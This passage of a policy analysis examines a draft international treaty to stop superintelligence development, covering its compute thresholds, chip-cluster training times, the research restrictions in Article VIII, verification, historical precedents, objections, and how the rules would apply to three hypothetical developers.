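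An earlier version of the authors' notes described runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations as having to be reported but not needing approval, but the revised notes omit this. The omission could affect which runs the presumption covers, because it applies only to unauthorised development.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The authors chose the number to make an illegally large training run on unmonitored chips too slow to be worth trying. Together, 16 of these chips have a peak speed of about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, and the time to reach the lowest limit is therefore:

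10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

The authors make the same calculation for 10²⁴ operations and for groups of other sizes. They give no times for 10²³, so the middle column scales up their figures for 10²²:

| H100 chips | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²³ | Time to 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
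| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days |

These times assume the chips run continuously at peak speed. At the 40% utilisation used in earlier examples, 16 chips would need about 18 days, six months and five years respectively.

The hardware limit therefore protects the 10²⁴ limit well, but it protects the limit on further training less well, because a group with 16 unmonitored chips could give an existing open-weight model more than 10²³ operations of further training within six months. A group could also try to train across several small sets of chips linked over the internet. The draft counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, and its memory limit is meant to make such training harder, but inspectors would first have to find the chips.

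For larger clusters, Article V gives states 120 days to locate the chips, move them to declared facilities and register them. Inspectors could then use cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that it produces the declared results. If the technical body still could not tell whether the chips were doing prohibited work, the operator would have to switch them off.

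### Why the authors chose compute

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they limit compute as "an available proxy" because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training. They also want to stop training before a dangerous model exists, since a government would otherwise have to control everyone who runs it.

The limit of 10²⁴ operations is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. It is also below the compute of models already in use when the treaty was drafted, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The draft sets the limit below the level at which models were expected to be dangerous, to allow for training methods that get more capability from the same compute.

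That is a sensible way to set a safety limit, but it makes the presumption about the developer's aim false in most cases just above the limit. A company that trained a copy of DeepSeek-V3 would get a chatbot that was ordinary in 2025, and the other states would have to treat it as a company trying to build superintelligence. The authors could defend this as a useful legal fiction, because a low limit blocks some harmless projects, while a high one might, on their view of the risk, be catastrophic. That argument supports prohibiting the run, but not saying that the people behind it wanted superintelligence.

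### The test-ban and blinding-laser precedents

The authors' main precedent for a numerical limit is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The cap was meant to hinder the development of larger warheads. A numerical limit also avoids arguments over what a vaguer term means.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty did not prevent arguments over measurement. In the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, based on disputed estimates from seismic waves, and the treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two sides had agreed on better verification. It is also an imperfect precedent for AI rules, because a warhead's yield is close to what the negotiators were worried about, whereas training compute is only an indication of what a model can do. Applying the yield limit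 also required no assumption about the aim of a test, whereas the draft AI treaty infers a developer's aim from the compute used.

The authors cite the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for banning a technology that does not exist yet. The protocol prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. An army therefore cannot escape the ban by giving the laser a second function, whereas a developer might escape the Texas Act's "sole intent" clause that way. But it does not cover accidental blinding by a laser with a legitimate use, such as a rangefinder, or prohibit testing a blinding laser.

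The authors consider that too weak for superintelligence, because one accident could be enough. Article I therefore goes beyond aims and prohibits activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, as later articles describe them. The compute limits determine which training is prohibited, but the drafters needed another test for research.

### The research that Article VIII restricts

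A researcher with a whiteboard and a few small experiments can discover a better way to train models, so no compute threshold will separate dangerous research from the rest. But leaving research unregulated would undermine the training limits. Scher and colleagues, in the 2026 conference version of their paper, cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model as good as one that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and sixteen unmonitored chips could train it in about a week.

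Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

Article VIII restricts research that makes AI more capable or more efficient, and research that would make the treaty harder to verify, such as new ways to manufacture chips that nobody can track or to train models on consumer hardware. The article also covers the design of more efficient AI chips, since a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide.

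A Research Controls division within the technical body sorts restricted research into two categories. Controlled research can continue under supervision, while states must prevent banned research, which the revised text also calls "prohibited". The division can move the boundary between the categories as the technology changes, and researchers can ask which category their work falls into.

The drafters provide several ways to find out whether people are obeying:

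- The technical body keeps a list of approved techniques, and a training run above 10²² operations may use nothing else. If inspectors find an unknown method in an approved run, somebody has probably done restricted research.
- American and Chinese officials may interview people who used to work on restricted topics or who work in neighbouring fields. The researcher's own government can supervise the interview.
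- Auditors from the two countries may work inside selected organisations, such as former AI companies.
- Officials may keep track of where former AI researchers work. An earlier version also mentioned their whereabouts.

The authors think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They also suggest paying some of these people to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did with former Soviet weapons scientists.

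### An engineer who wants a lower electricity bill

Suppose an engineer at a translation company invents a training method that produces equally good models with 40% less compute. The engineer wants to reduce the electricity bill and has no interest in superintelligence. But the method works for any language model, so another developer could now train a considerably better one with the same number of operations.

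The presumption of aim does not apply, because the engineer has not exceeded a training limit, but the prohibition covers the work without it. The authors write in their notes that the prohibition has to cover all research that "might make AIs more efficient to train", which describes the method exactly. The engineer's reason for the work is no defence. The authors describe their target as a narrow set of research "aimed at" superintelligence, but their rule depends on what research does, and much of the research it covers has an ordinary commercial aim.

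It is harder to say how small an improvement has to be before it stops mattering. Engineers adjust training settings every day and often save 1% or 2%. Article I requires a "material" advance but gives no number, so the Research Controls division would have to decide what counts. The company could ask beforehand, but it would then disclose a trade secret to a body that shares everything it receives with the American and Chinese governments.

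Another company might save money by storing and reusing its chatbot's answers to common questions. This does not change the model's parameters, and the draft's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" excludes techniques that don't change them, such as writing better prompts. But the authors' notes also count advances in how models run as algorithmic progress, so this company would need a ruling too.

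The draft makes exceptions for safe, specialised AI such as self-driving cars, but these are clearer for products than for methods. A car company could train a model to recognise cyclists, but if its engineers found a better training method, language-model developers could use it too.

Enforcement would depend on the size of the run in which the engineer used the new method. In an approved run above 10²² operations, inspectors could notice that the method was not on the list. Nobody would be checking smaller runs unless a colleague reported it. Engineers who discover something by accident are supposed to have a secure way to report it.

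### Objections to the draft

#### Verification

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given a few months before the draft appeared, Scher (2025) acknowledged that verifying compliance would be difficult, particularly distinguishing harmless AI work from dangerous work. Finding the chips is a large task in itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Running together at peak speed, 100,000 of them would pass 10²⁴ operations in under three hours.

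The authors reply that a site like that is hard to hide. The chips alone would use about 70 megawatts, which requires power lines that satellites can see. New chips are easier to follow, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them. Small clusters are harder to find. Article V allows 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but in an appendix the authors expect clusters of about 16 chips to take until the second year.

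The reply is convincing for large secret data centres but much less convincing for research. An inspector can count chips, but a government that wanted to cheat could keep a small research team in a military building, and the other side would have to rely on spies and whistleblowers to find it. Lord Tarassenko objected in the House of Lords that a moratorium would be unenforceable. He was not discussing this draft, but his objection applies best to Article VIII.

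#### Scientific freedom

The paper acknowledges that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argues that AI improves through both compute and better methods, so a limit on one alone would fail. It also cites precedents. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen discovered it. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar, California, voluntarily agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA.

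The nuclear precedent has two weaknesses. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy violates free speech. Nuclear weapons research also had few civilian uses, whereas better training methods help nearly every company that builds AI.

A government could also use the monitoring of chips and researchers against its opponents. Scher and colleagues concede that parts of the plan are open to authoritarian abuse, and suggest narrow powers, shared international control and transparency as safeguards. They argue that the current path is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That argument will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but those who consider it remote would be accepting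 surveillance for little benefit.

#### Progress without large training runs

The draft does not limit how long a finished model may reason about a question, and it lets existing models keep running. The authors recognise that their plan depends too heavily on the current way of building AI, in which progress needs a great deal of compute, and that the first reasoning models were an early sign of change. They say the plan would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon, but that delay would weaken it.

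By their estimate of a threefold efficiency gain each year, a developer with 10²⁴ operations in late 2026 can match a model that took 3 × 10²⁴ a year earlier. That closes the gap between their limit and the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. They also write that if a model could already cause a catastrophe, or do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, with more invasive measures. The draft contains no such controls. Governments could lower the compute limits later, but that would not stop people from using a dangerous model they had already downloaded.

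Critics might object that the plan is too lenient because it leaves the chips intact. A country that broke the agreement could start a large training run at once. If the chip industry were dismantled instead, rebuilding it might take a decade or more. The authors chose the milder version so that people could keep using today's AI, and they admit that they may not have found the best balance.

### The limits applied to the Firm, the Team and the Lab

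Assume that all three developers work in countries that have joined.

The Firm plans to use 3 × 10²⁶ operations, 300 times the threshold for a prohibited run. If it went ahead without authorisation, the other states would assume it was trying to create superintelligence, and evidence about medical discovery would not change that assumption. On 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, the Firm would pass the threshold of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. Inspectors could not wait for a report, so they would need to be monitoring the data centre before the run began.

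If the Firm had finished the model before the treaty took effect, it could keep using the model but add no more than 10²³ operations of further training, a three-thousandth of the original total. It could also ask to train a specialised medical model with approved techniques and fewer than 10²⁴ operations.

The Team's fine-tuning takes 10²¹ operations, a hundredth of the limit for changing an existing model and a tenth of the level at which monitoring starts. Its eight H100s are half the number allowed outside a monitored facility. The draft therefore does not restrict the Team. The Team's purpose is obvious and harmful, but making sexual deepfakes does not bring anyone closer to superintelligence. The draft would restrict the Team only if the Team invented a more efficient way to fine-tune models.

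The Lab's vaccine model takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is too few to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold or fall under California's law but twice the treaty's limit. Unless the technical body authorised the run, the treaty would treat a university vaccine project as an attempt to build superintelligence. The Lab would have a good case for an exception as a specialised scientific project, though officials might hesitate to grant one because the model could also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

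The Lab could instead stop at 9 × 10²³ operations, use only approved techniques and accept monitoring. The presumption would no longer apply, but the smaller model might be nearly as useful to someone designing a virus.
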